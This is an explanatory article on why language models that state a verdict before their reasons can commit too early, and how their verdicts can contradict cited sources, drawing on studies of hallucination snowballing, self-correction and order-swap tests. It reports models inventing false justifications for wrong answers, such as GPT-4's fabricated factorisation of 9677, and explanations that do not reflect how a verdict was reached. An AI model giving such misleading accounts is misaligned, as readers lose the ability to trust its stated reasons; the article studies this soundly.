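# Verdict-first answers from AI models, and contradictions between their conclusions and the evidence they cite

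## Verdicts, evidence and the order in which a model writes them

Large language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the AI summaries above many search results. When someone asks one of these models a question, it often opens with a verdict, the part of the answer that settles the question, such as "Yes", "No", a score out of ten or a label like "False". The reasons follow, sometimes with links to sources. An answer that opens this way is verdict-first, while an evidence-first answer works through the reasons and sources before reaching its verdict.

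A model that has to state its verdict first may do so before it has done the work that should decide it, and may then defend whatever it said. The verdict may also contradict the sources the answer cites. An answer can have either problem without the other, though people tend to treat them as one.

An invented case illustrates the differences. Someone asks whether the Ellerby footbridge was open in May 2019. A council notice reads, "The footbridge opened to the public on 3 June 2018." An engineer's report from December 2019 reads, "The footbridge closed for repairs on 10 January 2019 and reopened on 2 March. It has not closed since." Together, the two documents show that the right answer is yes.

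### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. To write an answer, the model takes the question and any other text it has received and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token using those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. Then the model runs again on the longer text. Most language models, including GPT and Claude, work this way, according to course notes from Calvin University. Stanford University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* calls such models "left-to-right" or, more technically, "autoregressive".

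Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, write the rule as a product. The probability of a text of n tokens is

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends only on the tokens to its left, and the procedure never changes a token once it is written. The model can therefore correct an error only by adding text after it, such as "wait, that was wrong".

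There are real answers in which this is plain to see. In January 2026 Landymore (2026), in *Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, reported what happened when people asked several systems whether 2027 was next year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with "No", gave the current date as 15 January 2026, concluded that next year would therefore be 2027, and then corrected itself. ChatGPT 5.2 made the same false start and also apologised for it. In both cases the wrong "No" stayed at the top of the answer, because the only place to put a correction was further down. Google's AI Overview never got as far as a correction. It put the current year at 2026, next year at 2028 and the year after that at 2027. (Gemini 3, Google's own chatbot model, got the question right.)

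The order of the verdict and explanation also affects the probability of an answer. Here Q is the question together with its documents, V is the verdict and E is the explanation. A model that writes the verdict first produces its answer with probability p(V | Q) × p(E | Q, V), while a model that writes the explanation first produces it with probability p(E | Q) × p(V | Q, E). The verdict can draw on the explanation only when the explanation comes first. Otherwise it draws on the question and documents alone, and the explanation then has to follow a verdict already written.

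Both products can describe exactly the same joint distribution over verdicts and explanations, so a model that had that distribution exactly right would say "Yes" equally often in either order. If a real model gives different verdicts in the two orders, writing out the explanation must affect the result in a way that the computation before the first token does not reproduce. Only experiments can settle whether this happens and whether it improves the verdicts.

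The network processes the whole question and both documents before it produces the first token of a verdict-first "No", and for a question about three dates this may be enough. According to the Calvin notes, a left-to-right model can't plan the ending before writing the beginning. This is true of the written text, but it is too strong if it means that nothing inside the network can anticipate what comes later. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) makes the safer claim that when a prompt demands the conclusion first, the model commits to an answer token before the reasoning that would inform it exists as text.

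Masked diffusion language models are an exception. They start from a row of blanks and predict all the positions at once, over many rounds. In each round they keep the tokens predicted with high confidence and blank out the rest to predict again. As Yu and colleagues describe it, an answer at the top of the page can therefore be among the last things such a model settles on.

### Where the sources come in

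A model writes a retrieval-grounded answer after receiving documents found by a search. According to Google's guide for website owners, the search system behind AI Overviews fetches relevant pages from its index, and the model uses them to write a response with links to supporting pages. The model may also generate several related searches. For a question about weeds in a lawn, Google's examples include searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

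A link often records what the model consulted before it wrote the sentence, but not always. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on text generation with sources, 126 of which used sources from outside the model. In 58% of those 126, the system retrieved documents before writing. In 18% it wrote the response and then looked for documents to match. In 20% the user supplied the documents, and in 4% the model searched while writing. According to the survey, retrieval alone produces no citations, so developers have to add a mechanism for them.

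Citations can also come early or late. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, distinguish systems that write the answer and its citations in a single pass from systems that draft the answer first and then attach or check the citations. Commercial products may mix the approaches. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says that in AI Mode, a more conversational search feature, the models find further supporting pages while the response is being generated. If the answer about the footbridge links to the engineer's report, the link doesn't show whether the model read the report before it wrote "Yes" or a later step searched for a source that fit.

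### Generation order and display order

Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, which the reader sees only as a summary or not at all. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who use Claude, the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results, drops the approaches that fail, and then draws on all this for the final answer. No setting gives developers the raw text, and at most they get a summary written by a different model.

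The essay *What Is Reasoning* explains that a model's hidden reasoning is ordinary text, which the model writes before its final answer and a program then routes into a separate stream. The left-to-right rule therefore still applies, and the verdict can depend on the hidden reasoning because that reasoning comes first.

Generation order is the order in which the model produces the parts of its answer, including any hidden reasoning. Display order is the order in which the reader sees them. The two can differ. In one of Anthropic's sample outputs, the model has to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It works through the repeated divisions in its hidden reasoning, reaches 21, and then opens its visible reply by stating that the answer is 21. The reader sees no working before the verdict, even though the model generated the working first.

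The same could be true of "Yes, the footbridge was open", and the reader has no way to tell. Claude can skip its thinking when a request is simple, and a yes/no question about a bridge looks simple. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists "none" among the reasoning settings developers can choose, and gives its common uses as voice, fast information retrieval and classification, where a short verdict is often the entire output. The setting may be disappearing from the most advanced models: OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers who used "none" to switch to "low", and Anthropic does not let developers turn thinking off in its strongest models. But OpenAI notes that some of its models can write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning, and it recommends a short preamble where speed matters. A verdict in such a preamble would come early in both orders.

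When a model's reasoning is hidden, the explanation that the reader sees is a second text, which the model writes after the reasoning has ended and, in a verdict-first answer, after the verdict. OpenAI's suggested wording for GPT-6.2 tells the model to write the final answer anew and not to copy or closely paraphrase its reasoning, because working notes are full of shorthand and hard to read. The reasons in the explanation may therefore differ from those that led the model to its verdict.

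### Why answers open with the verdict

The format is much older than language models. The US government's plain-language guide *Organize the information* tells officials to begin with their purpose and the bottom line and leave background for later, because people visit government websites to get answers quickly. The US National Archives' *Top 10 Principles for Plain Language* likewise puts major points before details. Business writers know the same advice as the Minto Pyramid principle, which Yu and colleagues name as one reason people ask models for answers in this order. Fact-checking articles also commonly carry a rating such as "False" at the top.

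Developers now give this advice to models. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* begins with "Lead with the conclusion", followed by a request for the evidence needed to support it. A data format can also lead a model to write its conclusion first, if the field for the answer comes before the field for the reasons.

Search summaries have spread the format furthest. Google puts the audience for its AI Overviews at more than 2 billion people, and says the summaries are meant to give the gist of a complicated question quickly, with links for anyone who wants more. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that the summary appears above the other results and that the page cuts long summaries short until the reader clicks "Show more", so the opening lines may be all that many people read. When Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April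 2026, a summary appeared for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

All of this advice is for writers who have finished thinking. An official who puts the bottom line first has already worked it out, so the advice affects only the layout of the page. The same is roughly true for a model with hidden reasoning. For a model without it, an instruction about layout also determines the order of work, which the person who wrote the prompt may not have intended.

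### Four answers about a footbridge

Here are four answers to the question about the Ellerby footbridge, each with a different fault. All of them are verdict-first.

| Fault | The answer as the reader sees it |
| --- | --- |
| Self-contradiction | No. According to the report, the bridge reopened on 2 March 2019 and has not closed since. |
| Citation contradiction | No. According to the report, the bridge closed for repairs in January 2019 and did not reopen until June. |
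| Unsupported claim | Yes. According to the report, the bridge reopened on 2 March 2019, after inspectors had tested the new deck. |
| Post-hoc justification | Yes. According to the report, the bridge reopened on 2 March 2019 and has not closed since. |

The second sentence implies "Yes", so a reader can catch the self-contradiction without opening either document. What the answer attributes to the report is accurate, but someone who takes the report as support for the whole answer, including the "No", would also count a contradiction of the source. Anyone counting contradictions has to decide beforehand whether to read citations that way. An answer with no citations can contradict itself too. Government Technology's *Does AI know that 1995 was 30 years ago?* (2025) reports AI Overviews that denied 1995 was 30 years ago and then, in the next sentence, stated that it was.

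The answer with the June reopening is internally consistent, and its error shows only when it is checked against the report. The explanation may even be how the model reached its verdict, since a model that misread the date could have reasoned from the misreading to "No". The claim that the deck was tested is a less serious fault. Neither document mentions an inspection or rules one out, so it may well have taken place, and the verdict is right without it. Xu and colleagues count these two faults separately, finding that 4.1% of claims conflict with the cited page and 7.0% concern something the page does not address.

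Nothing in the text of the last answer is wrong. But the model may answer "Yes" to almost any question about whether a bridge was open, and would then have answered "Yes" here even if the report had put the reopening in August. In that case, its explanation about the dates is a post-hoc justification, meaning that it played no role in producing the verdict. A different model could compare the dates properly and print the same two sentences. Telling the two models apart requires changing the dates in the report and asking again.

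Early commitment means settling on a verdict before working through the material that should decide it, and failing to revise it afterwards. It has no row in the table because no single wording identifies it. A model that settled on "No" too soon and then reported the dates correctly would produce the self-contradicting answer. A model that settled on "No" too soon and changed the dates to fit would produce the answer with the June reopening, but so would a model that misread the report.

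Answers like these raise several questions. Would the model have reached a different verdict on the footbridge if it had written out the dates first? Did the dates it gave affect the verdict? Do the sources support the conclusion and the claims attributed to them? If an answer fails in one of these ways, does changing the format fix the problem, or does the problem reappear somewhere else?

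## Early commitment: the argument that a verdict given first is given too soon

The case against verdict-first answers has four steps:

1. A model that writes its verdict first computes it without the written reasons.
2. Everything the model writes afterwards depends partly on that verdict.
3. Models prefer continuations that agree with what they have already written.
4. So a wrong verdict attracts wrong support.

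For a left-to-right model with no hidden reasoning, steps 1 and 2 follow from how the model produces text. They don't establish how much giving the verdict first matters. A verdict computed without written reasons could be as good as one computed with them, and the later text could depend only weakly on the verdict. Models also may not produce text that supports what they wrote earlier. Training can change this behaviour, and it may vary between models.

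For a model that reasons out of sight first, the worry is instead that it settled on something too early inside the hidden reasoning.

### What a change of order would show

In the earlier notation, with Q for the question and its documents, V for the verdict and E for the explanation, a verdict-first model gives a particular verdict with probability p(V | Q). To find how often an evidence-first model reaches the same verdict, add up the ways it can get there, one for each explanation it might write:

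P(V) = Σ p(E | Q) × p(V | Q, E), summed over every E

For a model with one coherent joint distribution, this sum equals p(V | Q). If the two numbers differ, the model's quick answer is inconsistent with its reasoned answer.

Suppose a model is asked about the Ellerby footbridge, and its first token is "Yes" with probability 0.7. When it writes the explanation first, it produces one of two types. Type A has probability 0.6 and leads to "Yes" with probability 0.1. Type B has probability 0.4 and leads to "Yes" with probability 0.8. The evidence-first probability of "Yes" is then

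0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.06 + 0.32 = 0.38

So the model answers "Yes" 70% of the time in one order and 38% of the time in the other. The difference alone doesn't show which order is better. The footbridge was open, so in this example the reasoning makes the model less accurate.

In the same example, giving the verdict first can also change which explanations the model writes. In the evidence-first order, type B explanations account for 0.32 of the 0.38 probability of "Yes", or about 84%. Suppose that after writing "Yes" first, the model chooses its explanation in those same proportions, and that it does the equivalent after "No". Type B then appears in about 63% of its answers, compared with 40% when it starts with the explanation. Each step is reasonable, since reasons for "Yes" are more likely to follow a "Yes". The problem is that the "Yes" was a quick guess, and the model treats it as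 given when it writes the explanation.

There is independent evidence that language models are not coherent in this sense. *CONTESTS* (2024) found that all the models it examined gave joint probabilities for spans of words that varied with the order of estimation. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the probability of a whole text should not depend on the order in which it is factored, but notes that experiments have found discrepancies. Neither paper measures how large the gap is for verdicts. Measuring that requires experiments that put the same questions in both orders.

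Even a coherent model can give different verdicts in the two orders, though. One reason is that the instruction to answer first is part of the prompt, so changing the instruction changes Q. Another is greedy decoding, used in many experiments, which always takes the most probable option. Suppose that in the example type A instead leads to "Yes" with probability 0.4 and type B with probability 0.9. The overall probability of "Yes" is now 0.6, so a greedy verdict-first model outputs "Yes". With the same probabilities, a greedy evidence-first model picks type A, the likelier explanation, and then outputs "No".

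### Snowballing hallucinations

The best-known evidence for the argument comes from early versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave both models three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, using only primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the answer was always no. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another, and the answer was again always no.

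GPT-4 began its answers with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.40% of the time. GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%, and both gave a justification for every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is actually 9685. When asked separately, GPT-4 recognised that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

Zhang and colleagues took the false claims supporting all the wrong answers and put them back to the same model in a new session. On average, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67%. They called the pattern hallucination snowballing, in which a model over-commits to an early mistake and then makes further mistakes that it would not otherwise make.

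They then added "Let's think step by step" to each question, so that the models would reason before answering. The error rates fell sharply.

| Questions | ChatGPT, direct | ChatGPT, step by step | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flights | 82.0% | 27.8% | 88.4% | 4.2% |
| Primes | 67.8% | 0.4% | 74.8% | 7.4% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that the first token was a bad place to answer these questions, but weaker evidence about the models' knowledge. Every question in a set had the same right answer, so the error rates partly measure a tendency to say one particular word. GPT-4 did much worse than a coin flip would have. Only about one in nine numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, so "No" is a sensible guess for a model that has not worked out the answer, but it is wrong every time in a set made up entirely of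 primes.

The self-rejection rates also need careful interpretation. Checking whether 9677 is divisible by 13 is easier than determining whether it is prime, because the question supplies the factor to test. The rates cover only false claims, so they don't show how often the models would have rejected true ones. They also varied a lot, with ChatGPT rejecting only 37% of its false factorisations.

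Zhang and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect errors when a model answers first. If some standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, a transformer (the type of network behind these models) cannot solve primality or route-finding in general within a single step, because the work is inherently sequential. Writing out intermediate results gives the network more steps. But the theory applies only to problems above a certain level of difficulty, so it gives no reason to expect failure on a question like the footbridge one, which requires comparing three dates.

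Reasoning first did not eliminate snowballing, because a model can also commit too early to a step in its reasoning. GPT-4 still got 58 questions wrong with the step-by-step prompt, and in 55 of those cases it recognised its false claim when asked about it separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT counted three flights out of a city that had two, and its next step relied on the flight that did not exist.

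### Holding back the verdict

Prompting a model with "Let's think step by step" changes more than the order of the answer and the reasoning, since it also elicits more detailed working than a one-line justification contains. Masked diffusion models allow a cleaner test because they can fill in the positions in a text in any order. An experimenter can therefore keep the layout the same and change when the model fills in the answer.

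In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave three such models 640 four-option arithmetic questions. Each response had space for reasoning, followed by a single slot for the answer letter. Normally, the models tended to fill the answer slot very early, so the researchers blocked it until about halfway through the process. For comparison, they instead blocked one reasoning token that the model would otherwise have settled at almost the same time as the answer.

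Delaying the answer gave higher accuracy than the comparison in all three models: 90.0% against 87.5% in LLaDA-8B, 90.6% against 88.4% in LLaDA-1.5, and 69.7% against 55.8% in Dream-7B. So settling an answer before writing the reasons can in itself lower accuracy, at least in these models. The size of the effect is harder to generalize, because reserving a slot for the answer made the models settle it much earlier than they do in ordinary writing, and most chatbots are not diffusion models.

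The team also found that asking for reasoning could make early commitment more common. On 1,069 primary-school maths problems, with a prompt that already allowed reasoning, 15.9% of answers were fixed before the model had written most of its reasoning. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised that share to 24.5%. In those cases the reasoning still appeared before the answer, but most of it could no longer change the result.

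### Choosing wrongly and not knowing

A model might get the first token wrong because it doesn't know the right answer, or because the right answer was a strong candidate but wasn't selected. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) distinguishes errors caused by ignorance from errors that a model makes despite having the knowledge. One way it provokes the second kind is by placing false question-and-answer pairs before the real question, such as one that gives helium as the element with the symbol H.

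Another group looked directly at the probabilities at the moment of answering. In Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, the measure is the total probability on every token that could begin a correct answer:

M = Σ p(t | Q), summed over every token t that begins an accepted form of the answer

A wrong answer counts as a commitment failure if M was at least 0.2. In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C" (for a name beginning with "Cathedral"), which adds up to about half for the correct answer. But "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, had the highest probability of any single token, 0.312, so greedy decoding picked it.

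The team tested instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, on 3,000 short factual questions each. The table gives some of the results, with percentages as shares of all wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Failures at the first token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (2.9%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 (6.0%) |
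| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6.0%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 (8.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10.2%) |

Larger models made fewer errors, but more of those errors were commitment failures. The trend held for any threshold between 0.1 and 0.4.

The range of 16% to 47% probably overstates how often the models favoured the right answer before giving a wrong one. In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token fit the right answer and the error came later. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability on "Adam" counts towards M even if the model favoured "Adam Levine" from the start. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this, but the analysis that comes closest to addressing it covers only cases where the first token was already wrong, which make up 3% to 10%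 of all errors.

The threshold is also low. The researchers found that M was well calibrated, meaning that it matched how often the models were right. A model with M at 0.2 is therefore right about one time in five, which is better than ignorance, but it is a stretch to call it knowing the answer. Any calibrated model will make some errors like this, just as many of the days on which a good forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain will stay dry.

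Given the same short-answer prompt, base models, which have not had instruction training, wrote filler before answering, while instruction-tuned models answered at once. When the tuned models picked a wrong first token, the average probability they gave it rose with model size, from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. In base models it stayed around 0.3. So instruction training seems to make models give the verdict first and assign it a higher probability, whether or not it is right. None of these tests let the models reason first, so they don't show how many of the failures reasoning would have prevented.

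### Do models side with their own text?

The most direct test of this puts the same error in two places. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted a mistake, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either into a model's own unfinished answer or into the user's message. Everything else stayed the same. A model that corrects the user's mistake but not the identical mistake in its own answer can't lack the necessary knowledge. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

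blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is the model's own) / (success rate when it is the user's)

A model that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages and 28% of those in its own text would have a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning. It was smaller in two of Anthropic's models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

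This supports the claim that models tend to leave their own errors uncorrected, which is not quite the same as defending them. In Tsui's 1 + 1 example, the model ends its answer after the wrong sum, without correcting it or giving false reasons for it.

Tsui also tested errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors came from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, far below the 87% that Zhang and colleagues reported for GPT-4. But the two tests were very different. Zhang's team chose questions for which false supporting claims would be easy to check, then asked the model about each claim separately. In Tsui's test, the models had to find the mathematical and factual errors themselves. It would therefore be wrong to assume that a model can usually recognize its ordinary mistakes.

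Later studies have found that errors in longer texts tend to follow other errors. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied fabrications, meaning claims that failed a check against outside sources, in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a fabrication was 1.08 times as likely after another fabrication as after a supported claim, and in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model it was 1.71 times as likely. The effect remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers containing both kinds of claim, which makes it less likely that the effect arose because some topics were harder throughout. But neighbouring claims may still share a difficult subtopic, so one error causing the next may not explain the whole increase.

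Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is too strong. The rate of fabrication after a supported claim fell from 74% to 29% over the same range of model sizes. Multiplying through gives a fall from about 80% to about 50% in the rate after a fabrication. The bigger model's errors cluster more, but it fabricates less often after either kind of claim.

False text from other sources can have a similar effect. *PHRBench* (2026) gave 18 models science and coding questions with either true or false background material, and accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with the false material. Models sometimes accepted the false premise, worked around it or corrected it, but they seldom both corrected it and reached the right answer. *MM-Snowball* (2026) planted false details in conversations about images, and models tended to stay consistent with the conversation rather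 than with the image. Part of the effect therefore comes from a tendency to follow whatever is already in the context, including text the model did not write.

Still, models sometimes reverse themselves in the middle of an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2 both did so when asked whether 2027 was next year, and Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 admit an initial mistake in a few cases. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after an error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training, so a verdict does not lock in everything after it.

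Tsui traces the problem to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words that mark a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains between 30 and 170. Training a model on just 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. Models do prefer agreement, but much of that preference seems to be learned, and developers can train models out of it. Models trained to reason at length should have less of it.

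Models also change their answers while reasoning at length. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) stopped models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer briefly switched and then switched back about three times per chain of reasoning. Because these changes came before a final verdict, they don't show that a model will retract a verdict it has already given.

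### The car wash question

When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres from home to get a car cleaned, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, by the independent researcher Heejin Jo, used this question to test the effect of putting the conclusion first. Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a ten-line prompt telling it to work through the situation, task, action and result. The model answered correctly in all 20 trials, and then in all of another 100.

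Jo then put the same four-part instruction inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from a real product, an interview coach. With one user profile the model was right in none of 20 trials, and with another it was right in 6. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which would push the model to give its conclusion before the reasoning that should produce it.

One response from a separate manual test fits this explanation closely. It opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four parts, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive. The model could evidently work out the right answer, but it put the wrong one first. The response is also a counterexample to the idea that models defend their first verdict, since the later text reversed it.

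The experiment is weak evidence about order. It used one question, with 20 trials for each version of the long prompt and hidden reasoning switched off. The prompts also differed in much more than order. The long one cast the model as a job candidate, supplied a background and asked for 30 to 60 words in most answers, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. The instruction "Lead with specifics, not generalities" does not clearly tell the model to give the verdict first. Changing only the user profile moved the score from 0% to 30%.

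Jo also counted how many answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. With the first profile, none of the 20 did. If the main problem were a hasty verdict followed by sound reasoning, some of those answers should have resembled the manual test, with the right point appearing only after the verdict. The early "Walk" may have steered the reasoning away from that point, or the long prompt may have left the model doing no real reasoning at all. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

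In a follow-up, *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) put the question to Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, 210 times under five different prompts. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving, the correct answer, 10 times. It gave no clear recommendation in the other 6. The short four-part prompt that had worked perfectly with Claude failed every time. Letting the model reason before its visible answer barely helped, although 9 of the 10 correct answers came from that setting.

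The hidden reasoning had at first appeared to help more. When Jo capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, the rate of wrong answers dropped as low as 45% under one prompt. But Jo then read the outputs and found that 31 had reached the limit in the middle of the reasoning and contained no answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the apparent improvement disappeared.

In one typical failure, the model's hidden reasoning compared walking speed, weather and effort. It briefly covered the possibility that the car was already near the car wash, but not how the car would get there. The model had plenty of space to reason before giving a verdict, but used it on the wrong considerations.

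## What changes when the same question is answered in the other order

An order-swap test asks a model the same question twice, with one prompt requesting the verdict first and the other requesting the reasons first. The experimenter then compares the two verdicts. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) compared these formats, calling them "predict-then-explain" and "explain-then-predict".

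The test measures agreement and the accuracy gap. Agreement is the share of questions that get the same verdict in both orders. The accuracy gap is the difference between the two orders in the share of correct verdicts. Agreement can be low even when the gap is zero, because changing the order may correct as many verdicts as it makes wrong.

### How often the verdict changes

In 2024 many chatbots answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9 and then gave arguments for that answer. In *Order Matters in Hallucination*, Xie (2024) found that Claude could get the comparison right when asked in the ordinary way but wrong when told to give its answer before its reasoning.

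Xie then tested four models on four sets of multiple-choice questions: 1,000 logic problems from LogiQA, 817 questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions, 1,531 exam questions in 57 subjects from MMLU, and 447 questions from BigBench about humorous changes to the names of films and musicians. Agreement between the two orders ranged from 66% to 90%. The table gives the results for two of the sets, in per cent.

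| Model | LogiQA: agreement | Correct, verdict-first | Correct, evidence-first | TruthfulQA: agreement | Correct, verdict-first | Correct, evidence-first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.0 | 72.5 | 72.4 | 89.7 | 83.4 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.8 | 60.4 | 62.2 | 80.7 | 71.8 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9 | 68.0 | 65.5 | 74.4 | 69.0 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 62.7 | 61.2 | 79.1 | 63.6 | 61.3 |

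Claude gave different verdicts on 130 of the LogiQA questions when the order was reversed, but the number it got right changed by only one. Xie's figures imply that the verdict-first answer was right on about 49 of the 130, the evidence-first answer on about 48, and neither on the rest.

It would be a mistake to put all 130 changes down to order. Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, so asking twice in the *same* order also produces some disagreement. If p(v) is the probability that a model gives verdict v in one order, two independent runs in that order agree with probability

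A = Σ p(v)², summed over every verdict v

A model that picks one option 80% of the time and another 20% of the time will give the same answer twice on only 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of such questions. Agreement of 68% between the two orders would therefore not be evidence of an order effect. Xie reports no same-order repeats, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is noise. Models probably favor one answer more strongly than this on most questions, but 66% to 90% is still best read as a lower limit on how well the two orders would agree without noise.

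The accuracy gaps are easier to interpret, because noise shifts verdicts in both directions. On MMLU, Llama got 76.4% of questions right verdict-first and 82.1% evidence-first, a gap of about 87 questions. The two orders disagreed on roughly 285 questions, so a gap of more than about 35 would be unusual if order made no difference. Gemini's gap was almost as large, at 71.4% against 76.9%. On TruthfulQA, three of the four models did better verdict-first, but by 0.8 to 3.4 points, which could more easily be chance.

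Xie also proposes agreement as an easily measured indicator of reliability, since models whose two answers agreed more often were usually more accurate. Some of this correlation is automatic, because two correct answers to a multiple-choice question must agree. The statistical evidence is also weak, because with only four models a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual significance test, and only 6 of Xie's 20 correlations do.

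Order can also change answers to questions that have no right answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) used three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters to simulate responses to a survey on affordable housing. Each of 90 sets of prompts came in three versions: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by a choice. When the explanation came first, agreement with the choice-only answers fell to 79.4% for Qwen 2.5, 70.3% for Phi-4 and 64.7% for Gemma 3. Agreement was higher for all three models when the explanation came after the choice and so could not influence it, which suggests that the request for an explanation does not account for the whole shift.

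### Nigeria and the vampires

Two of Xie's examples, both from Claude on TruthfulQA, show how order can help or hurt. One question asks whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize. When Claude answered first, it chose "No". It then mentioned that Nigerian-born Wole Soyinka won the literature prize in 1986, but argued that he had won it as an individual and the country had not. When it reasoned first, it mentioned Soyinka before choosing, and chose "Yes". This looks very much like early commitment, because Claude brought up the fact that should have decided the question only after it had answered, and then explained it away.

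The other question asks when you should watch out for vampires. When Claude answered first, it chose the right option, which is that you shouldn't, because vampires aren't real. When it reasoned first, it began by noting that vampires are fictional, but then accepted the question's premise, went through the folklore about night, darkness and the full moon, and missed the right answer. Xie calls this overthinking and suggests that verdict-first answers rely more on common sense.

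(The appendix prints the two prompts under each other's headings, so the instruction to reason first appears as the "answer-first prompt". The answers themselves are under the right headings, as their opening lines make clear.)

If each order fails on different questions, a model might do better when given both answers. Xie's method, reflexive prompting, asks the question in both orders, gives the model the two results, explains that they came from different orders, and has it review the logic before giving a final answer. On the Nigeria question, Claude's final answer was "Yes". Reflexive prompting did better than the ordinary prompt in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

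Reflexive prompting takes three calls to the model instead of one, so it is fairer to compare it with a vote among the ordinary, verdict-first and evidence-first answers. It scored higher than the vote in ten combinations, tied in two and lost in four, mostly by small margins. It did best when the two orders gave different answers. On those MMLU questions, Llama was right 62% of the time after seeing both answers, compared with 52% for the better single order. When all the first-round answers contained the same mistake, the model almost always kept it after the review.

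### Arithmetic, where order matters most

The effects are much larger when the verdict is a number the model has to calculate. Yu and colleagues built ReasonOrderQA, a benchmark of 1,000 such problems. Each problem is a passage of about 1,000 tokens, mostly filler, with statements such as "The secret key X is 7" scattered through it. The model has to find three or four numbers and put them into a formula. Two prompts ask for the same three parts (the numbers found, the working and the answer) in opposite orders, so both request the same amount of working.

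Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, got 91.8% of the problems right when it wrote its working before the answer and 29.4% when it wrote the answer first and its working afterward. Randomness in the model's output was switched off in both cases, so chance did not produce the gap.

LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, fell much less, from 69.0% to 57.3%. It started with 256 blanks and at each step permanently filled the one it was most confident about, so it could leave an uncertain answer blank until it had filled in the working below it.

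Yu and colleagues also tested LLaDA and Qwen on two sets of mathematics problems. They summarise Qwen's accuracy losses as 22% to 67% in relative terms and LLaDA's as at most 14%. Those figures make more sense as percentage points, because both models' relative losses on ReasonOrderQA exceed the stated limits. Qwen lost 62.4 points there, or 68% of its accuracy, and LLaDA lost 11.7 points, or 17%. The paper's conclusion gives a different limit for LLaDA, 4%, which may refer only to the primary-school maths set GSM8K, where it lost about 2 points.

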